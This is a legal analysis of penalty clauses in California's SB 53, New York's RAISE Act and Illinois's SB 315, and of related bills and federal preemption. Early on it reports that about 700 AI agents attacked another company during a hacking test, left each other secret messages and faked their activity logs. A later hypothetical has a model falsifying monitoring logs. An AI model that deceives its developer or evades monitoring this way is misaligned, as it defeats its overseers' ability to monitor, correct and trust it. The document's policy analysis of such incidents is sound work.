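| Harm from a catastrophic risk that comes true | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of property damage | Same numbers |
| Loss of control of a model | Death or bodily injury results | Death, bodily injury, or damage to or loss of property results |
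| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Outside a test designed to elicit this, and showing materially increased catastrophic risk | Outside a test designed to elicit this |
| A model reaches a danger threshold set by its developer | Not included | First time only |

Two of the four categories in the final law require "death or bodily injury", and there are no reports that anyone was hurt. This rules out the category for loss of control, even though OpenAI arguably lost control of its agents. It would also rule out the category for model weights, even if the agents had reached the weights of a frontier model on Hugging Face's servers.

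The intrusion doesn't fit the category for catastrophic risks. It resembled the conduct in the definition but didn't cause the required casualties or damage. A fall in a company's share price wouldn't count toward the $1 billion in damage, because the act excludes lost equity value.

Deception is the hardest category to rule out. METR, a nonprofit that investigated the intrusion, found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which looks like deceiving the developer to get around its monitoring. The law excludes behavior during an evaluation only for deception, and only if the evaluation was "designed to elicit this behavior", although Mission Local, the news site that published Pho's article, described all reportable incidents as happening outside an evaluation. OpenAI was testing whether its agents could hack, not whether they would falsify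 logs. It could reply that a hacking test invites a model to get around every kind of control, but this argument seems weak when the controls are its own.

This leaves the words "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". They arguably exclude the intrusion, since the agents were trying to get the answers to a test and caused far less than a billion dollars of damage. But when about 700 agents attack another company without anyone telling them to, the risk of a much worse attack has arguably gone up. Snow's statement, as reported, doesn't address this point, and he made it before METR and the research group Redwood Research published their findings in late August. An official's statement at a hearing doesn't bind a court, so the attorney general could still argue that OpenAI should have filed a report.

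Under the July draft, OpenAI would very probably have had to report. Its deception category did not require an increase in catastrophic risk, and the draft also covered a loss of control that damaged property, including intangible property. The report would have gone to the attorney general, the only official who can sue. In September, legislators moved incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services and limited several categories to cases of actual harm.

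If the law didn't require a report, the state can't penalize OpenAI for not filing one. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The public learned the details from OpenAI and the investigators it let in. Those investigators agreed not to examine how effective the company's safeguards were or how well it investigated and fixed the problem, so their report is of limited help in determining whether OpenAI followed its own framework.

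OpenAI could owe a penalty even without a reportable incident if it broke its framework or made misleading statements about it. SB 53 requires a company's framework to describe how it manages the risk that a model will circumvent oversight during internal use. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation into the hack. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

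### When a developer breaks its own framework

The Midas Project, an advocacy group that had supported SB 53, made an earlier complaint in early 2026. It accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI disputed the accusation, which did not involve an incident.

In such a case, the attorney general would have to show what the company's framework required on the day of the release, that the requirement applied to the model, and that the company didn't meet it. The attorney general wouldn't have to prove that the model was dangerous or that anyone was hurt. Even if a company describes its actions accurately, it might disagree with its critics about what the framework means.

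It is unclear how a court should read an ambiguous promise in a developer's framework. The company chose the words, so it seems unfair to let it benefit from their vagueness. The instruction to construe the act liberally also favors reading the promise against the company. But a civil penalty is a punishment, and judges hesitate to punish someone for conduct that a reasonable reading of the rule would allow. If developers usually win such disputes, they benefit from writing vague frameworks.

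The July draft had a partial remedy. From 2030, an independent auditor would have had to check each year whether a developer had substantially complied with its safety plan, identify any place where the plan was too unclear to tell, and send a summary to the attorney general. Legislators removed the audits in September. Without them, an outside group such as the Midas Project has to compare a company's published promises with what it chooses to disclose about its models, and both may be partly redacted.

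The penalty for an honest misreading is also less predictable than it would have been under the July scale, which set a maximum for such mistakes. Under the final law, a judge could reach similar figures by treating knowledge and risk as parts of severity, but a company can't be sure in advance that a judge will.

### Proposals to amend the law

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It was the first major AI company to call for changes to the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI had been less enthusiastic in 2025, when it wrote to Newsom that companies complying with federal or international frameworks should count as complying with state rules.

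Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes two requests that OpenAI made in a LinkedIn post. OpenAI wants the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents, meaning conduct that could get past another company's security controls and expose that company's confidential information. It also wants the law to require stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development, to stop models from getting around the developer's own controls.

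The first request would cover an event like the Hugging Face intrusion, and the word "could" would extend it to failed attempts. It wouldn't clearly cover an attack that destroys data or shuts down a service without exposing anything confidential. The request, as quoted, is about monitoring, so if legislators wanted the state to learn what the monitoring found, they would need to add such conduct to the definition of a critical safety incident. They would also have to change the penalty clause, which doesn't cover every violation of the act. A company that ignored a new monitoring duty would owe no penalty unless the duty appeared in the clause or in the company's own framework.

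Wiener thinks Newsom's veto of SB 1047 was the mistake. He told Mission Local he believed the earlier bill would have covered the intrusion. This is plausible for the bill's reporting requirement, because SB 1047 defined a safety incident as one that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. Whether the intrusion increased that risk would still have been open to dispute. Nathan Calvin, now general counsel at the policy group Encode AI, put more weight on SB 1047's mandatory audits, which he thought could have helped prevent such incidents. Two members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, told Mission Local they didn't regret it. Khanna argued that the federal government should regulate AI instead.

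Responding to the criticism, Newsom's spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, said SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". Every year from 2027, the Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature whether to update the act's definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, but it cannot change them itself. The required recommendations do not cover the penalty or the definition of a critical safety incident, which decided the Hugging Face case.

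Audit requirements may return before penalties rise. In February 2026, when the law had been in force for about a month, Wiener said it was too soon to judge it and predicted that audit requirements could return under California's next governor (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026). Two other California bills from 2025 also dealt with outside checks. The committee's July analysis of SB 53 mentioned Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 among bills on AI auditing. SB 813, as introduced, would have let private bodies certify AI models and given certified developers some protection in injury lawsuits. Both bills predate section 22757.15, and neither dealt with SB 53's penalties as introduced.

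In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify*, a long report on how to implement the law. One of its writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led the working group whose recommendations SB 53 was meant to carry out and has since joined Anthropic. Another now works at the Office of Emergency Services. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defended the law as a way to gather evidence about AI risks, so that later laws can rest on more than guesses, but wrote that it shouldn't be the last step. In their summary, they called on California to build its capacity to evaluate models, prepare for AI that automates AI research, and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They did not list higher penalties among these needs.

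## New York and Illinois: higher caps for repeat violations

From 1 January 2027, large frontier developers can owe civil penalties in New York and Illinois as well as in California. Both states copied much of California's SB 53, including its $1 million maximum, but raised the maximum to $3 million for each violation after the first. Neither act defines a "subsequent" violation. If the term includes violations committed before the state sues, the maximum total penalty for a company with many of them could nearly triple.

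### How New York's caps fell

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored the RAISE Act, which the legislature passed on 12 June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after legislators agreed to rewrite it, and she signed the new text on 27 March 2026. The table compares the three versions.

| | As introduced | As passed, June 2025 | As amended, March 2026 |
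|---|---|---|---|
| Cap, first violation | 5% of the compute cost of all the developer's frontier models | $10 million | $1 million |
| Cap, later violations | 15% of the same cost | $30 million | $3 million |
| Amount depends on severity | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on deploying a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes | Yes | No |
| Attorney general can seek an injunction under the act | Yes | Yes | No |
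| Yearly independent audit | Yes | No | No |

*Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, gives the earlier caps as $10 million and $30 million. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the text of the bill that passed, confirms both figures. Hochul signed that text unchanged, so the higher caps were briefly part of New York law. They were due to take effect 90 days later, about a week before she signed the amendments that replaced them.

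The New York State Senate's *A. 6453*, the version of the bill that Bores introduced, originally capped penalties at a percentage of what a developer had spent on computing power for all its frontier models: 5% for a first violation and 15% for a later one. A company that had spent $100 million, roughly the minimum for the bill to apply, faced at most $5 million for a first violation and $15 million for a later one. The flat caps of June 2025 equal those percentages of $200 million, so they lowered the maximum for developers that had spent more than that. For a company that had spent $1 billion, the maximum for a first violation fell from $50 million to $10 million, and the 2026 amendments then cut it to $1 million.

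The amendments also took away the state's power under the act to stop a dangerous model. The June text banned deployment that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused by a weapon of mass destruction or by a model's own criminal conduct without meaningful human intervention. "Deploy" included most uses of a model inside the company, other than training, development and evaluation. If a developer had broken the ban, the attorney general could have asked for an injunction, and a judge could have ordered the company to take the model out of service.

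A developer about to release a model could have challenged the use of that power by arguing that it hadn't violated anything yet, because most of the June duties, such as putting safeguards in place, had to be met "before deploying" the model.

The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, omits the ban and the injunction clause. A developer no longer violates the RAISE Act by releasing a model that its own tests show to be dangerous, as long as it describes the results honestly and hasn't promised in its framework to withhold such a model.

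The amended act is stricter about false or misleading statements. The June 2025 version prohibited only those a developer made knowingly. The amended act also covers careless ones, because its exception requires a statement to be both honest and reasonable.

### What section 1427 provides

The penalty clause is now section 1427 of New York's General Business Law and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the text published by the New York State Senate. The first of its three subdivisions sets the two caps and lists the four failures also listed in SB 53. A judge sets the amount "based on the severity of the violation", and the act doesn't define severity.

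The second subdivision rules out private lawsuits over violations of the act. A separate provision, section 1424, preserves rights and remedies under existing law.

Under the third subdivision, a developer can still argue that someone or something else may be responsible for harm resulting from a catastrophic risk or a critical safety incident. This makes little difference to whether the developer broke the law, since none of the four failures, such as reporting an incident late, requires harm. But it could affect the size of the penalty. If the attorney general argues that a violation was severe because people died, the developer can respond that a criminal who misused the model caused the deaths, though the judge may reject that argument.

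### Illinois adds a penalty for skipping the audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. The act has the same two caps as New York's and also ties the amount to severity. It adds a fifth failure for which a large frontier developer can owe a penalty: not having a third party carry out the yearly independent audit.

The audit clause closely follows the one that New York legislators dropped from A. 6453 before passing the bill. Neither the auditor nor the developer can have a financial interest in the other. The auditor's report must describe any material deviation from the act's requirements on frameworks, transparency reports and truthful statements. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish it and send it to the attorney general, with redactions where the act allows them.

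These caps could give a developer that expects bad findings a reason to skip the audit. Skipping it costs at most $1 million as a first violation, whereas an audit that reveals four violations could expose the company to $10 million in penalties ($1 million for the first and $3 million for each of the other three). But a missing audit report is easy to notice and would likely prompt an investigation. The skipped audit might also count as the first violation, which would raise the cap for each later violation to $3 million.

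Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. The act requires a civil action in which the attorney general proves the violation to a court, although the law firm Fisher Phillips told clients in *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois* that the attorney general "can levy a fine". The act also bars Illinois cities from regulating frontier models.

The exception is the disclosure statement, which developers file every year with the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, but every two years in New York. Like New York's office, the agency can impose a penalty without going to court if a statement is missing or uncorrected. The penalty is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year.

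In both states, the daily penalty is added to any other penalty under the act. A disclosure statement is arguably also a "document required to be published or transmitted", so the attorney general could try to collect up to $1 million more for the same omission. Both acts also forbid a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current statement. This is the only rule in either act that bars a company from running a model, and it applies regardless of how dangerous the model is.

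New York's duties all start on 1 January 2027. Illinois's start at different times, as its act specifies:

| Duty in Illinois | Starts |
|---|---|
| Incident reports, transparency reports, summaries of internal risk assessments, truthful statements | 1 January 2027 |
| Disclosure statement | 1 January 2027 |
| Publishing a frontier AI framework and complying with it | 1 January 2028 |
| Yearly independent audit | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after the company becomes a large frontier developer, if that is later |

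Illinois's law is unclear about the year between the first two dates. Large developers already have frameworks because California requires them. If one of these developers violates its framework in mid-2027, Illinois's penalty clause will already be in force, and it covers any large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". But Illinois doesn't require developers to comply with their frameworks until 2028. The developer probably has the better argument against a penalty, since it would be odd to punish a company for breaching a duty that hasn't started.

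### An example: two late reports in one year

Suppose that in 2027 a large frontier developer has two critical safety incidents, neither of which hurts anyone, with models it offers in both states. On 1 March, its engineers find that a model has been falsifying monitoring logs during ordinary work, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The company sends complete reports to both states on 11 March. In September, another model does the same, and the company again takes ten days to report it.

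SB 53 allows 15 days, so both reports would be on time in California. Illinois allows 72 hours from when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so both reports would be a week late there.

New York's wording may give the developer a defense, because the 72 hours run from "a determination" that an incident has occurred or from learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has. If the developer's safety committee didn't classify the March event as a critical safety incident until 8 March, the developer could argue that it reported within 72 hours of its determination. The attorney general would reply that this reading lets a developer extend the deadline by delaying its decision, which would defeat the purpose of the reasonable-belief test. The attorney general's reading fits the clause better, but the word "or" makes the developer's reading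 possible.

If the company is late with both reports in both states, the maximum penalty in each state is $1 million for the March report and either $1 million or $3 million for the September report, depending on whether the second counts as a subsequent violation. That makes a maximum of $2 million or $4 million per state. Because the two states can sue separately, the company could owe up to $4 million or $8 million in total.

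These figures probably don't multiply with each day a report is late. Both states' laws set a daily penalty for missing disclosure statements but not for late incident reports, which suggests that a late report counts as one violation no matter how late it is. This argument is harder for a developer to make in California, because the penalty clause there has no daily amounts for comparison.

The judge would still set each penalty according to the severity of the violation. Penalties for complete reports that arrived a week late and harmed nobody would probably be far below $1 million, so either cap would allow them. The dispute over the cap matters when a second violation is serious enough to deserve more than $1 million, for example if the company had hidden the September incident for months while the model continued to deceive it.

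### What makes a violation "subsequent"?

A violation could count as "subsequent" if the company had already violated the act, if a court had already found such a violation, or if the company had already violated the same duty. The table shows the maximum penalty in one state under each interpretation, assuming the attorney general sues over both violations together and no court has ruled against the company before.

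| What has to come first | Two late reports | A late report, then a false statement |
|---|---|---|
| Any earlier breach of the act | $4 million | $4 million |
| An earlier judgment | $2 million | $2 million |
| An earlier breach of the same duty | $4 million | $2 million |

The ordinary meaning of the words favors counting any earlier breach, because both acts distinguish a "first violation" from a "subsequent" one and neither mentions a judgment. If the state needed a judgment first, the higher cap would also rarely apply, since penalty cases can take years. Under that reading, a company that committed 20 violations before the first judgment would face at most $20 million instead of $58 million.

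A developer would argue that the higher cap is for companies that break the law again after being caught. In the example, the company sent its September report before anyone had told it that the March one was late. Many criminal laws that lengthen sentences for repeat offenders require a conviction before the new offense, and courts tend to read ambiguous penalty clauses in the defendant's favor. A judge who accepted this argument would then have to decide whether a settlement counts as a judgment. Companies often settle without admitting anything, so an attorney general who wanted the higher cap to apply next time would need to insist on an admission or a settlement that a court enters as a judgment.

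The interpretation that requires an earlier breach of the same duty has the least support in the text. Both acts list all the failures in one clause with one pair of caps. The version New York passed in June 2025 set its caps for violations of section 1421, which contained nearly all of a developer's duties, so a false statement after a late report would have been a later violation of the same section. Still, requiring a breach of the same duty would avoid some harsh results. Neither act limits how long an old violation counts, so if any earlier breach is enough, one late report in 2027 could triple the cap for an unrelated mistake in 2040.

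The interpretation that counts any earlier breach seems most likely to prevail, because it doesn't require a court to add anything to the statute. It is also less harsh than it first appears, since a judge can still set a small penalty for a minor violation under a $3 million cap.

New York may be able to clarify what counts as a "subsequent violation" without a lawsuit. The office in the Department of Financial Services can adopt rules to implement the act, a power that the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists among the main differences from California. The office could try to define the term in a rule, but the attorney general brings the suits, and a court might not follow the office's definition. The Illinois act gives its agency no general rulemaking power.

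### Why the states settled on similar figures

New York's final figures came out of negotiations between Governor Hochul and the legislature. According to City & State New York (2025), a political news outlet, Hochul first proposed a bill nearly identical to SB 53, and the two sides then used the California law as their base and made a handful of changes to strengthen it. The outlet wrote that SB 53 had itself undergone significant changes "at the behest of the wealthy and powerful AI developers". If that is right, the industry influenced New York's law partly through California's.

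The $3 million cap seems to combine New York's and California's approaches. Each version of New York's bill set the cap for later violations at three times the cap for a first one, as SB 1047 had, and tripling California's $1 million cap gives $3 million. The sponsors also got a shorter deadline for incident reports than SB 53 sets, along with the disclosure statements and a dedicated office, which SB 53 lacks. A New York framework must describe "in detail" how a developer "handles" each risk, while the Illinois act, like SB 53, requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" it.

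Hochul gave two reasons for the rewrite. In her approval message, quoted in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025), she objected that the original bill placed sweeping duties on developers "without adequate specificity". She also wanted consistency between states, and in a statement described the law as "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states" (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, 2025). President Trump had signed an order against state AI laws a week earlier. Supporters of such orders often complain that state rules conflict, which is harder to argue when large states pass nearly the same law.

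The lower caps made sense as part of this bargain, but the objection about specificity doesn't explain them, because legislators could have clarified the duties and kept a cap of $10 million. The objection also doesn't explain why they removed the entire ban on deploying dangerous models, though "unreasonable risk" is a vague standard for a company to follow.

When Illinois wrote SB 315, it could draw on California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The bill passed the House unanimously, and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it, the Daily Herald reported. Their support is notable because the bill required the audits that legislators had removed from the California and New York bills. The penalty caps may have made the audits easier to accept. At the signing ceremony, Attorney General Kwame Raoul, who will enforce the act, conceded that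 "one could argue that $3 million is not enough", but called it "a beginning step". Pritzker said that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to, according to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026).

### Has federal law displaced the state penalties?

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides state laws that conflict with it, which lawyers call pre-emption. By early December 2026, no federal statute, executive order or court ruling had overridden the penalties in California, New York or Illinois.

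Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on 11 December 2025, directed the US attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund, but it doesn't cancel any state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) recounts that the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over Colorado's AI Act of 2024. Colorado replaced the act with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court ruled, so the suits set no precedent for or against other states' penalty clauses.

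On 1 July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, voted to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. The statement would treat a law like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted" to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. Even if the FTC adopts the statement, it could not defeat a state penalty unless a court agreed with it. The preemption argument also seems weaker against the frontier laws, because there is still no comprehensive federal law on frontier AI for them to conflict with.

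The federal government has had more success stopping bills before they pass. In February 2026, the White House wrote to the Republican leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia plans to reintroduce it.

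Congress could override these penalties but has so far declined to. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that two House members released a draft in June 2026 that would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". The ban on enforcement would suspend the penalty clauses of all three states. In response, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing a three-year freeze.

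The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026, is narrower. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Section 9(b) would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. Those three areas cover nearly everything that the New York and Illinois penalties enforce, but a state might argue that duties it enacted before the federal law aren't "new." State laws that apply to businesses generally would survive, so an attorney general could still sue an AI developer under a consumer protection law.

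On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a revised version with what she calls "floor preemption". Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains that the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. Without the full text, it is hard to tell how a court would compare state and federal laws. Illinois's audits might be more protective than a federal rule while its penalties were lower, and the summary, as reported, doesn't settle whether penalties count in the comparison.

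The technology industry wants a single set of rules. At a panel on 1 December, Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, argued that inconsistent state requirements are especially costly for smaller businesses. This is a weak objection to these penalties because they apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and the duties they enforce are almost the same in all three states. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) also reports that Fiefia responded to proposals for a temporary freeze by saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI."

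Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, so Congress is less likely to pass a law in 2027 that simply cancels state penalties, though Trump can veto whatever it passes.

Both state acts also let developers comply by following federal rules. In New York, the office can designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as the state's. A developer that chooses to follow it complies with the state's reporting duty but must send the office copies of its federal reports. Illinois allows the same for its whole act, provided the federal standard also requires independent audits. In both states, a developer that chooses the federal standard and then fails to meet it violates the state act. New York could probably seek its usual penalty for this, because the provision is in the incident-reporting section, which the penalty clause cites. The Illinois provision is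 in a separate section that the penalty clause doesn't cite, so a developer could argue that the violation carries no penalty.

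## Bills that ask whether a critical risk materialised or could have

In California, New York and Illinois, the judge sets the penalty according to the severity of the violation. None of the three laws specifies whether severity includes harm that could have happened but didn't. Two bills from 2025, Michigan's House Bill 4668 and Illinois's House Bill 3506, would settle this by having the judge also consider whether the violation caused a critical risk to materialise or "could have resulted in" one materialising. Neither bill has become law.

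### The Michigan and Illinois texts

Michigan's *House Bill No. 4668*, which Republican representative Sarah Lightner introduced in June 2025, covers companies that used at least $100 million of computing power on general-purpose models in the past year. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act*, which Representative Daniel Didech filed as HB 3506 in February 2025, covers companies that have trained a single model at that cost. Both bills would require a developer to publish and follow a safety protocol, report on its risk assessments every 90 days, keep its test records for five years and hire an outside auditor every year, but their enforcement clauses differ.

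| | Michigan HB 4668 | Illinois HB 3506 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, without the words "per violation" |
| Severity and critical risk | The court "may consider" both | The court "shall consider" both |
| What the two factors affect | The penalty and any injunction | The penalty |
| Injunction after a violation | Yes | Yes |
| Injunction without a violation | If there is an "imminent critical risk" | If there is an "imminent threat of catastrophic harm to the public" |

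A Michigan judge could ignore both factors, but an Illinois judge who did so would make a legal error that the attorney general could appeal. The Illinois cap might cover a whole lawsuit, though, so a developer that skipped five tests could argue that it owed at most $1 million.

Both bills define a critical risk as a foreseeable risk that a developer's model will result in more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The harm has to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, from a cyberattack, or from a model acting with little human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. Harm caused by someone misusing the model counts only if the developer made it substantially easier or more likely. The original Illinois text also listed models that evade control and required only a "non-trivial" risk. The Illinois General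 Assembly's *Amendment to House Bill 3506* (2025), which a House committee adopted, removed evasion from the list and replaced "non-trivial" with "material", the word used in Michigan's bill.

Summaries sometimes give the damage threshold as $1 million instead of $1 billion. The House Fiscal Agency's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Transparency Act* (2025), an analysis for Michigan legislators, makes this mistake, and Capitol News Illinois (2026) makes it about the Illinois law that passed. An ordinary ransomware attack could count as a critical risk that materialised if the threshold were $1 million, but hardly any would at $1 billion.

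The Illinois committee approved HB 3506 by 7 votes to 4 in March 2025. The bill's official history, the Illinois General Assembly's *HB3506* (2025), shows that it returned to the Rules Committee three weeks later and has since gained only a co-sponsor. The Michigan bill had support from both parties, but Bloomberg Government's *Michigan Bipartisan Bill to Restrict Advanced AI Faces Gridlock* (2025) reported trouble less than three weeks after the bill was introduced. The latest entry in LegiList's bill tracker, *HB 4668* (2025), shows it in a House committee in March 2026.

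Didech later sponsored SB 315, the Illinois law, in the House. The law's penalty clause mentions only severity. A developer could therefore argue that Illinois legislators knew how to make potential harm count and decided against it, but this argument seems weak because the full House never voted on HB 3506 and SB 315's penalty clause closely follows California's and New York's.

### What "materialised" adds to severity

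A risk materialises when the event happens. Suppose a company skips a security test, and criminals use its model to shut down a hospital network. The attack kills 12 people and costs $80 million. No critical risk has materialised, since both figures are far below the thresholds. The judge could count the deaths under severity, or treat the attack as evidence that a much larger one could have followed. Because disasters above the thresholds are rare, nearly all cases under this factor would depend on whether a critical risk could have materialised.

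The clause also combines actual and potential harm in a single factor. A violation satisfies it whether it killed 5,000 people or could have done so but hurt nobody. A judge who thinks the first case is worse would have to rely on severity to distinguish them.

The violation itself must have been able to lead to the disaster, so it isn't enough that the model was dangerous. A report published two weeks late will rarely make an attack possible. A skipped test could, but only if the test would have revealed the danger, the company would have acted on the result, and its action would have prevented the attack. The company's own protocol would help the attorney general show that the company would have acted, because both bills require the protocol to set thresholds for intolerable risk and describe what the company will do if a model exceeds one.

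Neither bill specifies how likely the disaster must have been. If any possibility is enough, almost every violation qualifies and the factor doesn't separate serious violations from trivial ones. The definition of critical risk suggests a stricter test, since it requires the risk to be foreseeable and material, but "material" has no numerical threshold either. The term surely covers a one in ten chance of 100 deaths but not a one in a billion chance.

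Under the usual civil standard, the attorney general would have to show that there was, more likely than not, a material chance of a disaster, even if the disaster itself was unlikely. For example, an engineer can give convincing evidence that a bridge had a 1 percent chance of collapsing.

The case is harder if a developer skips the test and the model turns out to be incapable of helping anyone build a weapon. The developer would argue that its violation could not have resulted in anything. The attorney general would reply that the developer didn't know this when it released the model. The word "foreseeable" supports the attorney general's argument, since it concerns what a careful developer would have expected at the time, but "could have resulted" arguably depends on what the model could actually do.

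### Which evidence would serve

The best evidence would come from running the test that the company skipped. Both bills require test records detailed enough for qualified outsiders to repeat the tests, so the state's experts could run an earlier model's test on the new model. But neither bill requires a developer to keep the model itself, and the company may have changed or deleted it by the time of a trial.

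The attorney general could also use the assessments in the developer's regular risk reports almost as admissions. For each type of critical risk, a report must assess what the developer's most dangerous model could do without adequate safeguards, whenever this has changed since the last report. The yearly audit would identify broken promises, but auditors would not have to estimate the harm those could have caused.

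Incident logs would show whether anyone had tried to misuse the model and how far they got. Neither bill requires developers to report incidents to the state, although developers' protocols must describe when and to whom they will report them. Records of a near miss could therefore stay inside the company until the attorney general issued a subpoena or an employee came forward. Companies would also have to keep employees' anonymous warnings about critical risks for seven years, and those warnings could show what managers knew.

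Experts would have to estimate the rest, such as how many people wanted to build a weapon and how much the model improved their chances. The two sides' experts may differ by a factor of 100 or more, and there are no past AI catastrophes to compare their estimates with. Environmental regulators often avoid this problem by sorting potential harm into broad grades instead of estimating probabilities.

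A company that tests its models thoroughly creates more evidence that the state can use against it than one that skips tests. The bills partly correct for this by making it a violation to skip a test that the company committed to in its protocol.

### The same skipped test with three endings

Suppose a company has promised to test every model for whether it can help someone make a pathogen. It skips the test for one model to meet a launch date. The model does provide such help, and four months pass before the company notices and fixes the safeguards. The story could then end in three ways:

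- **No event.** Nobody misuses the model during those months.
- **Near miss.** Someone uses it to grow a pathogen, but the police find the laboratory by chance before anyone falls ill.
- **Disaster.** The pathogen spreads and does $2 billion of harm, including a monetary value for the deaths.

To estimate the potential harm, suppose that half the experts put the chance of the disaster at 0.2 percent and the other half at 1.8 percent. The average is 1 percent, which makes the expected harm $20 million. If a near miss or a disaster is nine times as likely when the higher estimate is correct, then seeing one raises the probability of that estimate from 50 to 90 percent. The average rises to about 1.6 percent and the expected harm to about $33 million. Four months without an event hardly change the average, since both groups expected that.

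The table shows the penalty, assuming it equals the harm the judge counts. In the last column, the judge uses the larger of the two figures to avoid counting the same deaths twice.

| Ending | Realised harm only | Potential harm only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No event | $0 | $20 million | $20 million |
| Near miss | $0 | $33 million | $33 million |
| Disaster | $2 billion | $33 million | $2 billion |

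A judge needs to consider both realised and potential harm to set different penalties for a disaster, a near miss and a violation that posed no critical risk. If only realised harm counts, the near miss gets the same penalty as the violation that posed no critical risk, and if only potential harm counts, it gets the same penalty as the disaster.

A cap of $1 million removes most of these differences. Every nonzero figure in the table becomes $1 million, so a judge who considers both kinds of harm would impose the same penalty in all three cases. The judge could instead reserve the full $1 million for the disaster and reduce the other penalties in proportion. This keeps the ranking, but the penalty falls to about $16,000 for the near miss and $10,000 if nothing happens, and $10,000 is probably less than the test would have cost. The graded maximums that California dropped from SB 53 would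 have kept some of the differences, at least between harmless violations and dangerous ones.

### Why outcomes might count for more

Realised harm is usually easier to prove than potential harm because there are records of it, such as death certificates and repair bills. The 1 percent chance in the example is only an estimate. If the judge believed an expert who put it at 0.1 percent, the potential harm would fall from $20 million to $2 million. Companies can reasonably object to penalties that depend so heavily on which expert the judge believes.

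Even after a disaster, the state would have to show that the violation led to it, and the company could argue that the attacker would have succeeded with a competitor's model. People also tend to overestimate how predictable an event was once it has happened, so a judge may be too harsh on a company whose precautions were reasonable.

The other argument is that the penalty should reflect the harm to victims. Most people would find it strange if a company paid the same penalty whether skipping a test led to 300 deaths or none. A higher penalty after a disaster can show how seriously the public takes the deaths, although the money goes to the state rather than the victims' families.

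### David Lewis on punishment and luck

The philosopher David Lewis examined this question for attempted murder in *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance* (1989). In his example, two men, Dee and Dum, each shoot at an enemy. They are equally malicious and try equally hard, but Dee kills his victim and Dum misses. The law punishes Dee far more severely. Lewis found no good reason for this in the usual purposes of punishment. The two men deserve the same, their conduct was equally dangerous, and the public needs the same protection from both. Deterrence doesn't justify the difference either, because a person who shoots makes no further choice about whether to hit.

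The argument fits AI developers fairly well. A company can choose whether to run a test, but after releasing a model, it has little control over whether a user plans to kill someone. If two companies skip the same test and only one is unlucky, it is hard to explain why the other should pay no penalty.

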